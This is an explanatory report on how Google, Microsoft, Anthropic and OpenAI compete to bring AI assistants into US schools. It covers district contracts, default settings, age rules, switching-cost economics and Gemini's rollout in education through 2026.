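# How Anthropic, Google and Microsoft compete to put their AI assistants in schools

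## The January 2026 announcements and how schools get AI assistants

An AI assistant is a general-purpose chatbot or agent that answers questions, drafts text, explains topics or carries out tasks when someone types a request in ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude. All four companies now offer versions for education, many of them free. They compete hardest in the United States, where "K–12" means kindergarten through the end of high school, roughly ages 5 to 18.

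Google dominates technology in American schools, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google To Turn Off its AI Tools For School Children By Default* (2026), an AFP wire story. Classrooms across the country use Gmail, Docs and Google Classroom, which teachers use to set, collect and mark schoolwork. US schools issue Google's cheap Chromebook laptops more often than any other device. Microsoft sells a rival package of school accounts and software called Microsoft 365 Education. Anthropic had no comparable presence in schools and has mostly approached teachers directly.

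### What Axios reported

*Anthropic, Google and Microsoft fight to win teachers*, published by Axios on 21 January 2026, called the classroom the next major battleground for AI companies. According to the report, when students began using ChatGPT for homework in late 2022, many people saw chatbots as cheating tools that schools should ban or block. By early 2026, that resistance was giving way to a belief that AI was here to stay and that students who avoided it might end up unprepared. The companies saw this change as an opportunity. Axios argued that whichever company won over schools could shape how a generation learns and deals with AI for years.

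Three announcements within a week prompted the report. Anthropic said it would bring AI tools and training to more than 100,000 teachers and alumni of Teach For All, a network of independent organisations in 63 countries whose teachers work in under-resourced schools. Google added features to Gemini, including free full-length practice papers for the SAT, the US college entrance test, and a link to NotebookLM, its tool for studying from a chosen set of documents. Microsoft introduced free AI training and credentials for teachers, along with a free year of premium software for college students.

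Axios gave no figures for the shift in opinion it described, and the shift did not hold everywhere in 2026. By September, New York City had paused its younger students' use of generative AI. Axios was also wary of the companies' promises, noting that education technology firms had predicted a transformation of schooling for decades, with mixed results at best. "Youth habits drive markets," it quoted Tammy Wincup, chief executive of Securly, which sells online safety services to schools, as saying. She added that most AI companies do want to improve education but also want product loyalty.

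The companies had already been working on the complaint about cheating. In August 2025, Tech Brew (2025) described Claude's Learning Mode, which Anthropic designed to help students think through a problem instead of giving them the answer, and reported similar efforts at OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.

### Generation Alpha, and who the offers were for

Axios was referring to Generation Alpha, the usual name for children born from about 2010 to the mid-2020s, though writers differ by a year or two on when it starts. American children normally enter kindergarten at five, so the oldest members were 15 or just 16 in January 2026 and in ninth or tenth grade. In the 2026–27 school year, Generation Alpha makes up every grade from kindergarten to tenth and much of eleventh. The oldest high school students still belong to Generation Z, and the youngest of Generation Alpha have yet to start school.

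Much of what the companies announced that week was for people outside Generation Alpha. Microsoft offered a free year of premium software to students in higher education, nearly all of whom are too old to belong to that generation. Microsoft's *New White House commitments empower teachers, students, and job seekers* (2025) had already offered every college student in the United States twelve free months of Microsoft 365 Personal, which includes Copilot. The training Microsoft announced in January was for teachers and school leaders.

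Anthropic's programme was also for teachers. Anthropic (2026) mentioned more than 1.5 million students, but these are the students the Teach For All network serves, not children using Claude. Anthropic does not allow minors to use Claude.

Some of the January offers did reach children. Microsoft's Study and Learn Agent is a study companion for students aged 13 and over, and Campus Technology's *Microsoft Intros New AI-Powered Teaching and Learning Tools* (2025) had already listed it for preview that November. The SAT papers in Google (2026) suit students in the last years of high school. Google also agreed to power writing and reading coaches from Khan Academy, a nonprofit that makes free lessons. The education nonprofit Bellwether says the coaches are for grades 5 to 12, which includes children of about ten. Axios said the AI giants were making "an all-out push to be Gen Alpha's favorite".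 Based on that week's announcements, this description fits Google best and Microsoft in part. It fits Anthropic only in that teachers influence what their pupils come to know.

### How an assistant reaches a pupil

Most American public schools belong to a district, a local authority that runs a group of schools and buys their software with public money. The first way an AI assistant reaches schools is through the district's contract. District leaders decide what to buy, but AI has made that decision less visible because the assistant often comes with software the district already has. Google began bundling Gemini and NotebookLM into its existing education contracts in April 2025, according to eMarketer's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic bet on classrooms for future AI sales*, which draws on reporting by the Financial Times. Microsoft includes Study and Learn and a lesson-planning tool called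 Teach in Microsoft 365 Education at no extra cost, and offers the fuller Microsoft 365 Copilot in a separate academic version. A district with such a package can get an assistant without approving a new bill, and the company pays to run the free part.

States sometimes influence how their districts adopt AI. In June 2026, Utah's State Board of Education announced that it would launch Gemini for Education across the state's public schools in partnership with Google, according to SmarterArticles' *Google Gemini in Classrooms* (2026), a blog post on consent. Ohio has instead required every district since the summer of 2026 to have a policy on when teachers and students may use AI.

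The contract gives a pupil a school account, which the child uses for classwork at no charge to the family. Google (2023) describes its school accounts as secure, private and managed by education administrators, the district or school employees who control which services the accounts can use. Administrators also mark which users are under 18. Google blocks those users from a fixed list of services, including the blogging service Blogger and the payment service Google Pay, whatever the administrator chooses. Gemini is not on that list, so the administrator decides whether those users can use it.

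That choice is a setting in a control panel that decides whether a particular child sees the assistant. It takes staff time but requires no licence fee. Much depends on the default setting, because a busy administrator may not change it for months or may not know it exists. In 2025, Google's *How we're working to keep students safe in the AI age* assured schools that features like Gemini were off for teenage students until administrators turned them on. In August 2026, Google turned on the Gemini tab in Classroom for students of all ages in districts that had already given students access to Gemini.

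Districts normally take time to evaluate a new tool before students get it. In *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* (Jiang, 2026), an Education Week article, MIT education technology researcher Justin Reich said that districts had to decide about Gemini almost immediately in August. Google responded that it had announced the plan in June and that administrators could turn Gemini off at any time.

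Schools can find it hard to carry out even a clear decision about Gemini. Michael Martin, the principal of Plymouth High School in Ohio, said Gemini was off because the teachers as a whole had no training in it. Photographs with the same article show a social studies class at the school using the Gemini app for the first time, on 28 August. Jiang does not explain the discrepancy. But Gemini appears in several places, including its own app and a tab inside Classroom, and Wincup said that administrators end up playing "whack-a-mole" to work out where students can use it.

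Teachers can also bring in an assistant without a district purchase. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teachers in November 2025 and Anthropic launched Claude for Teachers in July 2026, both free to verified US K–12 staff. Smaller firms, such as Brisk Teaching, MagicSchool AI and SchoolAI, had been supplying teachers with AI tools for a couple of years before that (Education Week, 2026).

On this route, pupils usually get lessons or quizzes made with an assistant such as Claude, but they have no account and don't use it themselves. Anthropic's January announcement gives an example from Bangladesh, where a teacher built a maths game with boss battles and a leaderboard for sixth and seventh graders, over half of whom struggled with basic numeracy.

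A child can also open a personal account at home or on a phone, which the school neither pays for nor controls. The family pays for any subscription, and the company covers the cost of a free version. Google's *5 new ways we’re helping students and young people learn and grow* announced in 2025 that parents would manage younger children's access to Gemini through Family Link, the company's parental control app, while administrators would continue to manage access for school accounts. A parent could therefore decide whether an eleven-year-old uses Gemini on a personal account, while a district employee decides independently about the child's school account.

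Switching off an AI assistant at school has a limited effect because students can still use it through personal accounts. Martin said that nearly all the students at Plymouth already had access to Gemini through their smartphones. Axios noted that high school graduates are encouraged to convert their school Google accounts into personal ones, and that they can then lose the protections of FERPA, the federal law on the privacy of education records.

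### Who may use which assistant

Jiang set out the four companies' rules for students in Education Week on 1 September 2026, shortly after Google's August change.

| Assistant | Access for K–12 students, September 2026 | Who can open it to them |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Google) | All ages, where the district had already allowed students to use the Gemini app or Gemini Notebook | District administrator, who can also turn it off |
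| Copilot (Microsoft) | Off on arrival; available from age 13 once enabled | District administrator |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Free teacher workspace closed to students; a teen version runs on personal accounts | The student or family, outside the school's accounts |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Closed to minors; the classroom product is for teachers only | No one |

In the Gemini row, "all ages" means students of all ages, not every school, since Gemini stayed off wherever a district had switched it off for students. Robbie Torney describes the same limit in *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools*. He has no motive to play down the change, since he works for the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the children's media group Common Sense Media, which had rated the school version of Gemini "High Risk" in January.

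The companies' age rules let them reach very different shares of Generation Alpha. A child who is 13 at the start of the school year is typically entering eighth grade, so almost no one in a lower grade can use Copilot. Thirteen is also the age at which COPPA, the federal law on collecting children's personal data online, stops applying. OpenAI has a product for teenagers but does not supply it through districts. Of the four companies, only Google offers its assistant to elementary school children through their school accounts.

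Google's row of the table is due to change. On 3 November 2026 the company said that its search engine and its Gemini products, including Gemini Notebook and the Classroom tab, would be off in K–12 pupils' accounts until administrators "explicitly turn them on" (quoted in Schwartz, 2026, *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools*). The inclusion of Search caused an immediate dispute because schools that refused the AI tools would also lose the search engine, as ABC News' *Google will cut off search access for students* (2026) reported. Google later said that schools could have Search without Gemini, though Search would still include AI features.

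The new default had not taken effect by 17 November, according to SmarterArticles. McNeal (2026), in *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI*, says it will take effect early in 2027, while Google told AFP that the controls would go worldwide, starting in the United States, and that it had not set a date. Until it does, the September description of Gemini applies. Afterwards Gemini, like Copilot, will need an administrator to turn it on, but the passage Schwartz quotes sets no minimum age, so an administrator could presumably still turn it on for a class of seven-year-olds.

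### Timeline, 2025 and 2026

- **April 2025:** Google begins bundling Gemini and NotebookLM into its existing education contracts.
- **August 2025:** Anthropic and its rivals promote study modes for students.
- **4 September 2025:** Microsoft offers US college students a free year of Microsoft 365 with Copilot.
- **October 2025:** Microsoft announces Teach and the Study and Learn agent.
- **November 2025:** OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teachers.
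- **15–21 January 2026:** Microsoft, Anthropic and Google make the announcements that Axios reported.
- **2 June 2026:** Utah's State Board of Education announces Gemini for the state's public schools.
- **14 July 2026:** Anthropic launches Claude for Teachers.
- **10 August 2026:** Google begins turning on Gemini in Classroom for students of all ages.
- **2 September 2026:** New York City announces a one-year pause on student-facing generative AI through eighth grade.
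- **3 November 2026:** Google says it will turn Gemini and Search off by default for K–12 accounts.

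## Why companies offer schools free or cheap assistants

When an assistant is free, the company pays for the computing power used to answer each pupil's questions. The usual explanation is that companies hope to earn this money back when the pupils are adults. According to eMarketer, a market research firm, the Financial Times reported in July 2026 that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were betting that students would later become paying customers. eMarketer itself thinks the companies want students to keep using the assistant they used in class in their first job and throughout their careers.

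Companies give schools access for nothing, or for less than it costs to provide, because they expect it to bring in paying customers later. Students get used to the assistant and build up notes, files and past conversations in it, so moving to a rival would mean learning another product and leaving some of that work behind. Later, at home, at university or at work, they or their employers would pay for the assistant they already know.

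Companies have also tried this with college students, who can become paying customers sooner. Brookings' *Generative AI is coming for our students* reports that in 2025 OpenAI offered them two free months of ChatGPT Plus, its paid version, and Elon Musk's company xAI did the same with its assistant SuperGrok. Google offered a full year of Gemini Advanced and two terabytes of online storage. When that year ends, a student who has filled the storage has to pay for it, delete files or move them elsewhere. Companies have to wait much longer for schoolchildren to become customers, since a ten-year-old who uses Gemini in class in 2026 will finish high school in about 2034.

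### How switching costs work

Economists use the term "switching cost" for whatever a customer loses by moving to a rival. Customers are locked in when switching costs keep them with a product they would otherwise leave. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), a survey of the economic research, traces these costs to investments that a customer has made in one seller and would have to repeat with another. The investment may be equipment, the work of setting up a relationship, or the time spent learning a product. It can also be psychological. The survey cites research in which people came to prefer products they had chosen earlier or had simply been given.

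The simplest model in their survey has two identical sellers, one buyer and two periods. Suppose that a service costs $10 to supply in each period, and that the trouble of switching sellers is worth $3 to the buyer. In the second period, the seller who already has the buyer can charge almost $13, because switching to a rival that charges $10 would cost the buyer $13 in total. Both sellers expect this, so each is willing to give up $3 at the start to win the buyer. Competition therefore pushes the first price down to $7, which is below cost. Over the two periods the buyer pays $20, the same as the cost of supplying the service.

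In this model, a below-cost first offer is ordinary competition and does not harm the buyer. Farrell and Klemperer call the pattern "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing and give the example of banks that offer gifts for opening an account. They explain that real markets often work less well than the model because sellers rarely commit to later prices, and competition at the start does not always return all of the later profit to buyers.

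When a school district accepts a free or cheap assistant, the people who may pay for it later are its students, once they are adults. Farrell and Klemperer point out that sellers compete hardest for the buyers whose early choices matter most, and that this raises the question of who gains when different people pay the higher prices afterwards. A district saves money on software in 2026, but its graduates might pay more in 2036 for an assistant they didn't choose, though they will also have had years of free use.

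It is uncertain whether they would pay more. Farrell and Klemperer think switching costs are more likely to raise prices than to lower them. Cabral (2012) called the evidence ambiguous because most studies found higher prices, but some found the opposite.

The theory also helps to explain why companies care so much about people who have never used an assistant. These people are not yet attached to a product, and every school year brings in more of them. According to Farrell and Klemperer, an established firm that has to charge everyone the same price may prefer to keep it high for existing customers, which lets newer firms win over new customers. Google, however, can give Gemini to pupils for free and still charge adults, so a newer firm such as Anthropic or OpenAI cannot simply undercut it in schools.

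### What ties students, teachers and districts to a product

Students are tied to an assistant mostly by habit. They learn where its features are, what it does well and how to get a useful answer from it. This lock-in is weak because learning a second product largely removes it. A student who uses Gemini at school and ChatGPT on a phone loses little by choosing either one later. But habit is the only one of these ties that students are certain to keep when they leave school.

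Teachers have more to lose by switching assistants because they build things with them. EMARKETER's *Gemini goes to school* describes Gems, custom versions of Gemini that teachers can base on a particular curriculum and share across a school or district. A teacher who switched would have to rebuild their Gems, and so would every colleague who relied on them. Sharing therefore creates a network effect, in which a product becomes more useful to each person as more people adopt it.

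A company can also make it easier for teachers to move their work to another assistant. Anthropic's *Claude for Teachers* (2026) announced that the company would open-source its teaching skills, the ready-made instructions Claude follows for classroom tasks, so that other developers can use them. The free offer looks more like the opening price in the economists' model. Verified teachers get Claude for Teachers free until 30 July 2028, when many of them will have two years of lesson plans made with it.

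Districts have the most to change if they switch suppliers: pupils' accounts, laptops, staff training, privacy reviews and contracts. Public bodies also tend to stay with a supplier. Farrell and Klemperer cite a 1993 study by the economist Shane Greenstein, which found that US federal agencies buying mainframe computers in the 1970s were likely to choose their existing supplier again, even after allowing for other reasons they might prefer it. Districts may also leave a product's default settings unchanged. All this keeps the assistant available to pupils while they are at school, but the company still has to persuade them to use it after they graduate.

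### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company spends $12 a year to serve each student for six years, roughly from seventh grade to the end of high school. Each student who becomes a customer then brings in $100 a year for the next ten years. Later income is worth less than the same amount today, because money received today can be invested. At a discount rate of 10%, a dollar due in a year is worth about 91 cents now.

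If every payment falls at the end of a year, the calculation is:

- **Cost of serving one student:** 12 × (1 − 1.1⁻⁶) ÷ 0.1 = about $52 today.
- **Income from one adult customer:** 100 × (1 − 1.1⁻¹⁰) ÷ 0.1 ÷ 1.1⁶ = about $347 today.
- **Break-even point:** 52 ÷ 347 = about 15%.

The offer therefore pays for itself if it raises the share of students who become customers by about 15 percentage points. For example, if 20 students in 100 would have subscribed anyway, about 35 must subscribe for the company to break even.

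The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row of the table below changes one of them and leaves the others alone.

| Assumption | Cost per student, today's value | Income per customer, today's value | Extra customers needed per 100 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | $52 | $347 | 15 |
| Serving a student costs $4 a year | $17 | $347 | 5 |
| Serving an adult uses up half of the $100 | $52 | $173 | 30 |
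| A fifth of adult customers leave each year | $52 | $180 | 29 |
| Free service starts in first grade and lasts 12 years | $82 | $196 | 42 |

Whether the offer is realistic depends most on the cost of running the assistant. A small change in later habits is enough if that cost is $4 a year, but the company needs a large one at $12. According to a market report summarised in Fortune's *AI's free-for-all phase may be coming to an end* (2026), 13% of Anthropic's users pay, the highest share in the field. In the basic example, the school offer alone would have to add more than 13 paying customers per 100 people. Companies can also earn money from employers who buy assistants for their staff, and some can sell advertising.

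Google offers Gemini to pupils of all ages, even though the youngest seem the worst investment because the company pays for them longer before it sees any return. Future subscriptions alone seem a poor explanation for this. A likelier reason is that adding younger children costs little once a district has the software, or that districts prefer one system for every grade.

The example leaves out competitors. If Google and Microsoft both give schools an assistant, each offer partly offsets the other. Neither company can easily withdraw, because its rival would then be the only one supplying pupils. An offer can therefore be worth keeping even if it doesn't increase the company's number of customers.

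It also assumes that adults choose their own assistant, but at work the employer often chooses. Fortune reported in the same article that JPMorgan had removed Claude from the AI tools available to its staff in Hong Kong because of the wording of Anthropic's licence terms. An employee's habit of using Claude then no longer helped Anthropic at work. The example also leaves out any money that districts pay, any product improvements from use in schools, and the cost of a public backlash.

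### Whether early habits last

The clearest evidence that early preferences last comes from packaged supermarket goods. Bronnenberg, Dube and Gentzkow (2012), in *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, combined records of what people bought with where they had lived. People who now live in the same area have access to the same brands and see the same prices and advertising, so if those who grew up elsewhere still buy different brands, their past is the likely reason.

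The three economists found that brand preferences lasted a long time and explained 40% of the geographic variation in brands' market shares. According to a seminar abstract for *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, experiences from 50 years earlier still had a significant effect on what people bought.

This supports the idea behind the school offers, but it does not fully apply to software. Rival brands of the same packaged food may hardly differ, so a shopper gives up little by staying with a familiar one. Assistants differ more, and they change every few months. The shoppers had also chosen their brands themselves or grown up with them, while pupils use what their district provides.

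Computers are a closer comparison, and Apple is the usual precedent. Apple put its Apple II computers into many American schools in the 1980s. Digital Trends describes how this could lead to sales at home while the children were still young. Most parents did not know how to use a computer, so it made sense to buy the kind their children already knew. The analyst Ross Rubin, in TechRadar's *I don't think Googlebooks are just Chromebooks* (2026), also credits Apple with bringing children who grew up with the Apple II to its later Mac computers.

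Rubin gives no figures for how many made that move, and by the 1990s, when many of those children were starting work, most personal computers ran Microsoft's Windows. Apple is much stronger now. Its share of US consumer PCs was 29.4% in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm Omdia published by I-Connect007 (2026). But it is hard to credit the school programmes for this, because Omdia linked the latest growth to a new laptop, the MacBook Neo, and Apple has had 40 years of other products since the Apple II.

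Apple did not keep its hold on schools either, losing it within a few years to Google's cheaper Chromebooks. iPads and Mac laptops made up about half of the mobile devices shipped to US schools in 2013, according to a 2017 press report quoted by OSnews. Digital Trends puts Apple's share lower, at 34% in 2013 and 21% by 2015. Chromebooks accounted for 58% of mobile devices shipped to schools by 2016, according to THE Journal's *Chromebooks Surge in Schools as Apple Slides* (2017). The research firm behind that figure attributed the rise to affordable devices combined with Google's software.

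Chromebooks then became a test of whether habits formed at school last into adulthood. A pupil who started ninth grade in 2016 is now about 24. If early use were enough to create a lasting habit, Chromebooks should by now be common among young adults, and their share of the whole market should be rising. In June 2025, Google's Chrome OS had 2.71% of US desktop computer use, compared with 63.2% for Windows and about 24% for Apple, according to StatCounter figures reported in *Linux surpasses 5% market share on US desktops for the first time* (Jacobs, 2025). Many American schools are closed for part of June, so the Chrome OS figure probably misses some use by pupils, which makes it a better guide to use by adults.

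Google stood to gain a lot, because schools buy only a small share of the computers sold in the United States. Omdia's *US PC Market Returned to 3% Growth in Q4 2025* (2026) reports that 8.8 million of the 71.5 million machines shipped in 2025, or about 12%, went to education.

Tom's Hardware's *Google Chromebook marks its 15th anniversary* (2026) calls Chromebooks "firmly entrenched" in K–12 education and blames their failure elsewhere partly on Google's slowness. The laptops went on sale in 2011 but could not run apps from Google's Play Store until 2016 or Linux programs until 2018. Google and its partners also tried expensive models, which did not interest buyers in that price range. The features that schools like, such as low prices, sturdy cases and central control, matter less to an adult buying one laptop, and familiarity with Chromebooks did not make up for how badly they suited adults.

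Google is trying again with Googlebooks, laptops based on its Android system and designed around AI. Rubin sees them as a chance to offer a more capable machine to the generation that grew up with Chromebooks, just as AI is changing what people expect from a computer. *Google says Chromebook updates end in 2034* (Schoon, 2026) reports that many existing Chromebooks will be able to move to the new system.

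The Chromebook comparison is limited because a person can give up the laptop and keep the Google account. Gmail and Docs work just as well on a Mac or a Windows PC. Laptop figures are therefore a poor guide to how many former pupils still use Google's online services. Those services are a better comparison for Gemini, which comes with the account rather than with a particular machine.

### Why a chatbot may be easier to leave

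Switching AI assistants is easier than switching computers. Replacing a Chromebook means buying another computer, but an adult who is tired of Gemini can open the free version of ChatGPT or Claude in the same browser and type the same question in ordinary English. Most of what that person has learned about asking good questions still applies. People can also use two or three assistants at once, and many switching costs disappear when a customer already has an account with the rival.

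Users often have a reason to try another assistant. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026), in *12 July 2026*, observed that the leading AI companies overtake each other every month or two and that none has a lasting lead. Users also leave for reasons unrelated to quality. Fortune reported a measurable rise in people uninstalling ChatGPT after OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon in February 2026. Some may have come back, but the episode suggests that leaving was not hard.

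Memory could change this, because an assistant with memory keeps information from one conversation to the next, such as which parts of algebra a student finds difficult, which explanations have helped and how far an essay has got. A student who switched to a rival would have to supply this information again, which is the kind of repeated investment that Farrell and Klemperer describe. The longer a student has used an assistant, the more they would lose by switching.

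Since January 2026, students have been able to use NotebookLM inside Gemini to ask questions that draw on both the web and materials their teachers have approved. Axios noted that this made adoption easier for schools already using Google's products. It also gives students and teachers more stored files to move if they leave those products.

Connected accounts may matter even more, because an assistant that can look through a person's email, calendar and documents can do jobs that a separate chatbot cannot. Google and Microsoft already run those services for schools and for many employers. Anthropic has to link Claude to services that other companies own, and it released new connectors to do this along with Claude for Teachers. Users can change assistants without moving their files if connectors work well, but changing becomes harder if the owner of the email service reserves the best features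 for its own assistant.

Farrell and Klemperer argue that companies partly choose how hard it is for customers to switch. Large firms may prefer products that do not work with rivals' products, while smaller firms often gain from compatibility. By that reasoning, at least in schools, Anthropic has more to gain than Google from rules or tools that let people move their files and the assistant's saved memory to another assistant.

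Google gains if pupils copy their work into a personal account when they graduate. The school controls the original account, so anything left there cannot tie a graduate to the company. A graduate who transfers the work keeps years of stored files and becomes someone Google can earn money from. *How Google took over the classroom*, Business Standard's republication of a 2017 New York Times article, cites a Google executive named Rochelle, who said that Google's general privacy policy applies to emails and files once students have transferred them. "Personal Gmail accounts may serve ads," Rochelle said, but Google never scans files in Drive for advertising.

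### What the companies and their critics say

People outside the companies have described this strategy bluntly. Mike Fisher, an analyst at the research firm Futuresource Consulting, told the New York Times in 2017 that winning people over to an operating system early brings loyalty "potentially for life". The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group critical of Google, quoted former Google employee Vijay Koduri as saying that technology companies know that the earlier children get used to a platform, the more easily it becomes "a lifelong habit".

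Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, made the same charge in November 2026. He said Google's technology in schools was about "developing lifetime brand loyalty", not learning, the Associated Press reported. Tammy Wincup's January remark to Axios about product loyalty was milder.

These statements are informed opinion, and none proves what a company intended. Fisher was an outside analyst, and Koduri no longer worked at Google. Golin campaigns against Google's products in schools, and Wincup's firm sells schools safety services that AI makes more necessary. A month after the 2017 New York Times article, Richard Lee Colvin wrote a rebuttal arguing that it had seriously overstated the case for a Google takeover of education.

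The companies themselves describe their aims as educational. Leah Belsky, OpenAI's vice president of education, said in the Financial Times report that every student will grow up with AI and that "It's our job to help shape how students use the technology." She did not mention future sales, but a company that shapes how students use AI is also well placed to sell it to them. Drew Bent, Anthropic's education lead, told Education Week in July that Claude for Teachers came from the company's efforts to support teachers and improve learning. Google says on its UK education site that it wants to give every learner the skills to tackle the future's biggest challenges.

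These aims deserve to be taken seriously even though they suit the companies. Some of the programmes make little sense as a way to find future subscribers. Many of Teach For All's teachers work in countries where few families could afford $100 a year for software, and their pupils cannot use Claude anyway. Anthropic also plans to study how Claude for Teachers affects teachers' well-being and practice in Detroit's public schools, and the results could be unwelcome. Fortune's *Why OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic are funding millions in teacher training* (2025) reported that the American Federation of Teachers, the country's second-largest teachers' union, also sees a public purpose, and that the union and the companies say they share the goal of training the future workforce.

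The companies also get feedback from teachers, which is useful immediately, whether or not any pupils become customers. Elizabeth Kelly, Anthropic's head of beneficial deployments, told Axios that the teachers in the Teach For All programme are "co-architects" who influence how Claude develops for education. Bent told Education Week that teachers had said existing AI tools did not meet the teaching standards they have to follow.

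eMarketer goes further and claims that every prompt, essay draft and homework exchange helps the companies refine their models. It gives no source for this. Asking teachers what they need is very different from training a model on pupils' conversations, and evidence of the first is not evidence of the second.

Reputation is another motive. Tech Brew's *AI companies are making a big push into education* (2025) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google wanted their assistants to be known for more than cheating. Students in Anthropic's focus groups kept bringing up "brain rot", and Bent said a tired student will take a full answer late at night if the assistant offers one. A product that teachers recommend is easier to defend to parents, school boards and legislators than one that pupils use in secret.

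Finally, schools can become paying customers. EMARKETER notes that Google charges for AI features beyond the basic ones in its free education package, and Microsoft does much the same with Copilot. A free assistant lets teachers and administrators try the product before the district decides whether to buy the upgrade. This income can arrive within a year or two, so a company can plan for it without guessing what today's pupils will want as adults.

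## Google: Gemini inside the software schools already use

Google can try this approach, a free assistant first and paid upgrades later, in more schools than its rivals can. More than 150 million students and teachers use Google Classroom, part of Google's package of school accounts and software, Google Workspace for Education, according to a company figure that Jiang reported. The figure is worldwide, so it only roughly indicates how many American pupils Gemini could reach.

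More than nine in ten US districts planned to buy Chromebooks for students or staff in 2026, according to EdTech Magazine's *How K–12 Districts Can Prepare Today for Googlebooks* (2026). That figure doesn't show how many each district planned to buy, but Counterpoint Research's *Apple's MacBook Neo* (2026) found that Chromebooks make up most K–12 classroom devices. Counterpoint attributes this partly to how well they work with Workspace, and adds that long relationships with schools' IT staff make it hard for Apple to enter the market.

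Most pupils now have a school device. CoSN, an association for school technology leaders, surveyed 607 of them between January and March for its *U.S. State of EdTech 2026* (2026). Of those leaders, 90% reported a device for every middle school student and 78% one for every child from kindergarten to second grade. The survey counts all brands together.

### Why Gemini needs no new purchase

A district that uses Workspace already has the licence it needs for Gemini. Gemini now comes with Education Fundamentals, a free licence that Google has required for every active student and staff member since 2024. The district has also accepted Google's terms, created the accounts and sorted them into groups, so the only step left is for an administrator to choose the Gemini setting.

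Google made this easier by changing how it classifies Gemini. Workspace's "core" services, such as Gmail and Classroom, fall under the education contract and carry no advertising. Its "additional" services fall outside that contract and may carry ads. Google's *A Guide to AI in Education* (2025) mentions parental consent only for services outside the core. Gemini was an additional service for teenagers when Google's *Expanding access to the Gemini app for teen students in education* (2024) announced that it would soon become a core service for districts on paid editions. By June 2025 the education terms covered Gemini for everyone. The change may have meant that some districts no longer had to ask parents for permission.

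CoSN's survey suggests that districts prefer an AI assistant that comes with software they already have. This year 53% of districts had or planned AI for teachers inside office software, such as Gemini or Copilot, up from 41% in 2025. Over the same period, the share with a separate general-purpose AI tool for teachers fell from 30% to 23%, the only kind of AI project to decline. The survey did not cover the reasons for these changes, and it does not separate Google from Microsoft.

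Schools can use Gemini without Classroom, because Google also connects it to Canvas, Schoology and Moodle, rival systems for setting and collecting schoolwork. In June 2026 Google said it would also let outside education software read information from Classroom while keeping the school's data secure. If that works well, schools will be able to combine Google's software with competitors' products more easily, which a company that cared only about lock-in would not want.

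### How Gemini reached younger pupils

In May 2024, Google began selling schools and universities two Gemini add-ons for Workspace, both limited to users aged 18 and over, according to Campus Technology's *Google Introduces New LearnLM Models for Students, Gemini Features for Education* (2024).

Google had let teenagers use Gemini on personal accounts since November 2023. It held back access through school accounts while it gathered feedback and built more controls, as THE Journal's *Google Brings Gemini AI to Teens in the Classroom* (2024) reported. In June 2024 it announced free access through US school accounts for students aged 13 and over, if their administrators agreed. It also planned to offer Gemini to teenage students in more than 100 countries, according to Google's *Updates on how we're using AI to support students and educators*.

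A year later, Google removed the minimum age for using the Gemini app with a school account, according to *The Gemini app is now available to all education users* (20 June 2025). Users under 18 get stricter content rules and a short introduction to using AI responsibly. The first time they ask a factual question, Gemini automatically checks its answer against Google Search. After that, pupils have to click a button to run the check, which young children may not think to do.

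Ten days later the company named the school version Gemini for Education. Kirtikar (2025), in *New Gemini tools for students and educators*, described it as the Gemini app with Google's premium AI models included and, soon, much higher usage limits than the free consumer version. A pupil could have a better assistant at school than on a free account at home. Google also made Gemini in Classroom free for every edition of Workspace and added more than 30 tools for teachers, including one that writes vocabulary lists with definitions and example sentences.

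Gemini in Classroom was at first for teachers, but from autumn 2025 they could build a Gem from class materials and attach it to an assignment for students of any age. Google supplied four templates, including "Quiz me" and "Study partner". Some children could therefore use Gemini through Classroom almost a year before Google gave them their own Gemini tab in August 2026.

### Guided Learning and LearnLM

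Google introduced Guided Learning on 6 August 2025 in response to complaints that chatbots do pupils' homework for them. *Guided Learning in Gemini* (Heymans, 2025) compares two responses to the same physics problem. Ordinary Gemini gave all the information at once, while Guided Learning started by breaking the problem into steps. Guided Learning also asks open-ended questions, adapts its explanations to the learner, and can add diagrams, videos and quizzes.

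The feature grew out of LearnLM, a family of AI models that Google fine-tuned, or trained further, for teaching. Google set up a team of AI experts, neuroscientists and cognitive scientists in 2022 to work on AI for learning. According to Heymans, the team found that giving an ordinary model better instructions was not enough to make a good learning tool, so Google put what it knew about teaching into the training. In 2025, Google built LearnLM's abilities into Gemini 2.5, which it called the world's leading model for learning.

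Gomes and Ibrahim (2025) wrote in *AI and learning* that Google wants AI to help people understand a subject, not offer them a shortcut. But they also described Guided Learning as optional, so a pupil who wants to finish an essay by midnight can use ordinary Gemini instead. Heymans admitted that learners told Google they wanted to get from quick answers to deep understanding but didn't always know how.

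In June 2026, Google announced a switch that will let a teacher lock pupils' screens to Guided Learning during class (Mennuti, 2026, *Building AI tailored for education, with educators in the lead*). The switch is part of a set of classroom controls that works only if the teacher and all the pupils have Chromebooks and the school has a paid edition or add-on. It can't help with homework done on a phone.

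Google also planned a free version that teachers could assign in Classroom. On 3 November the company began adding Guided Learning to every Google Classroom worldwide and testing it in Search at selected US schools (Rojas, 2026, *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide*). Phillips (2026) announced this in *Designing responsible AI for learning*, along with the new default settings for school accounts.

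### The January 2026 announcements

Google made its January announcements at Bett, an education technology show in London. Of the features announced, the SAT practice tests are the easiest to try. A student types "I want to take a practice SAT test" and Gemini produces a full-length one. It then shows where the student did well or badly, explains any answer on request and can draw up a study plan, according to *Prep for the SAT with practice tests in Gemini* (Walport, 2026).

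Google based the tests on material from The Princeton Review, a test preparation company, and called that material "rigorously vetted". Using it should make the questions more like the real exam. But the vetting applies to the source material, and Walport does not say that anyone at The Princeton Review checks the explanations Gemini gives each student. Google was still promoting the tests in August, when its *Keep your SAT prep on track with practice tests in Gemini* (2026) noted a surge in searches for SAT preparation.

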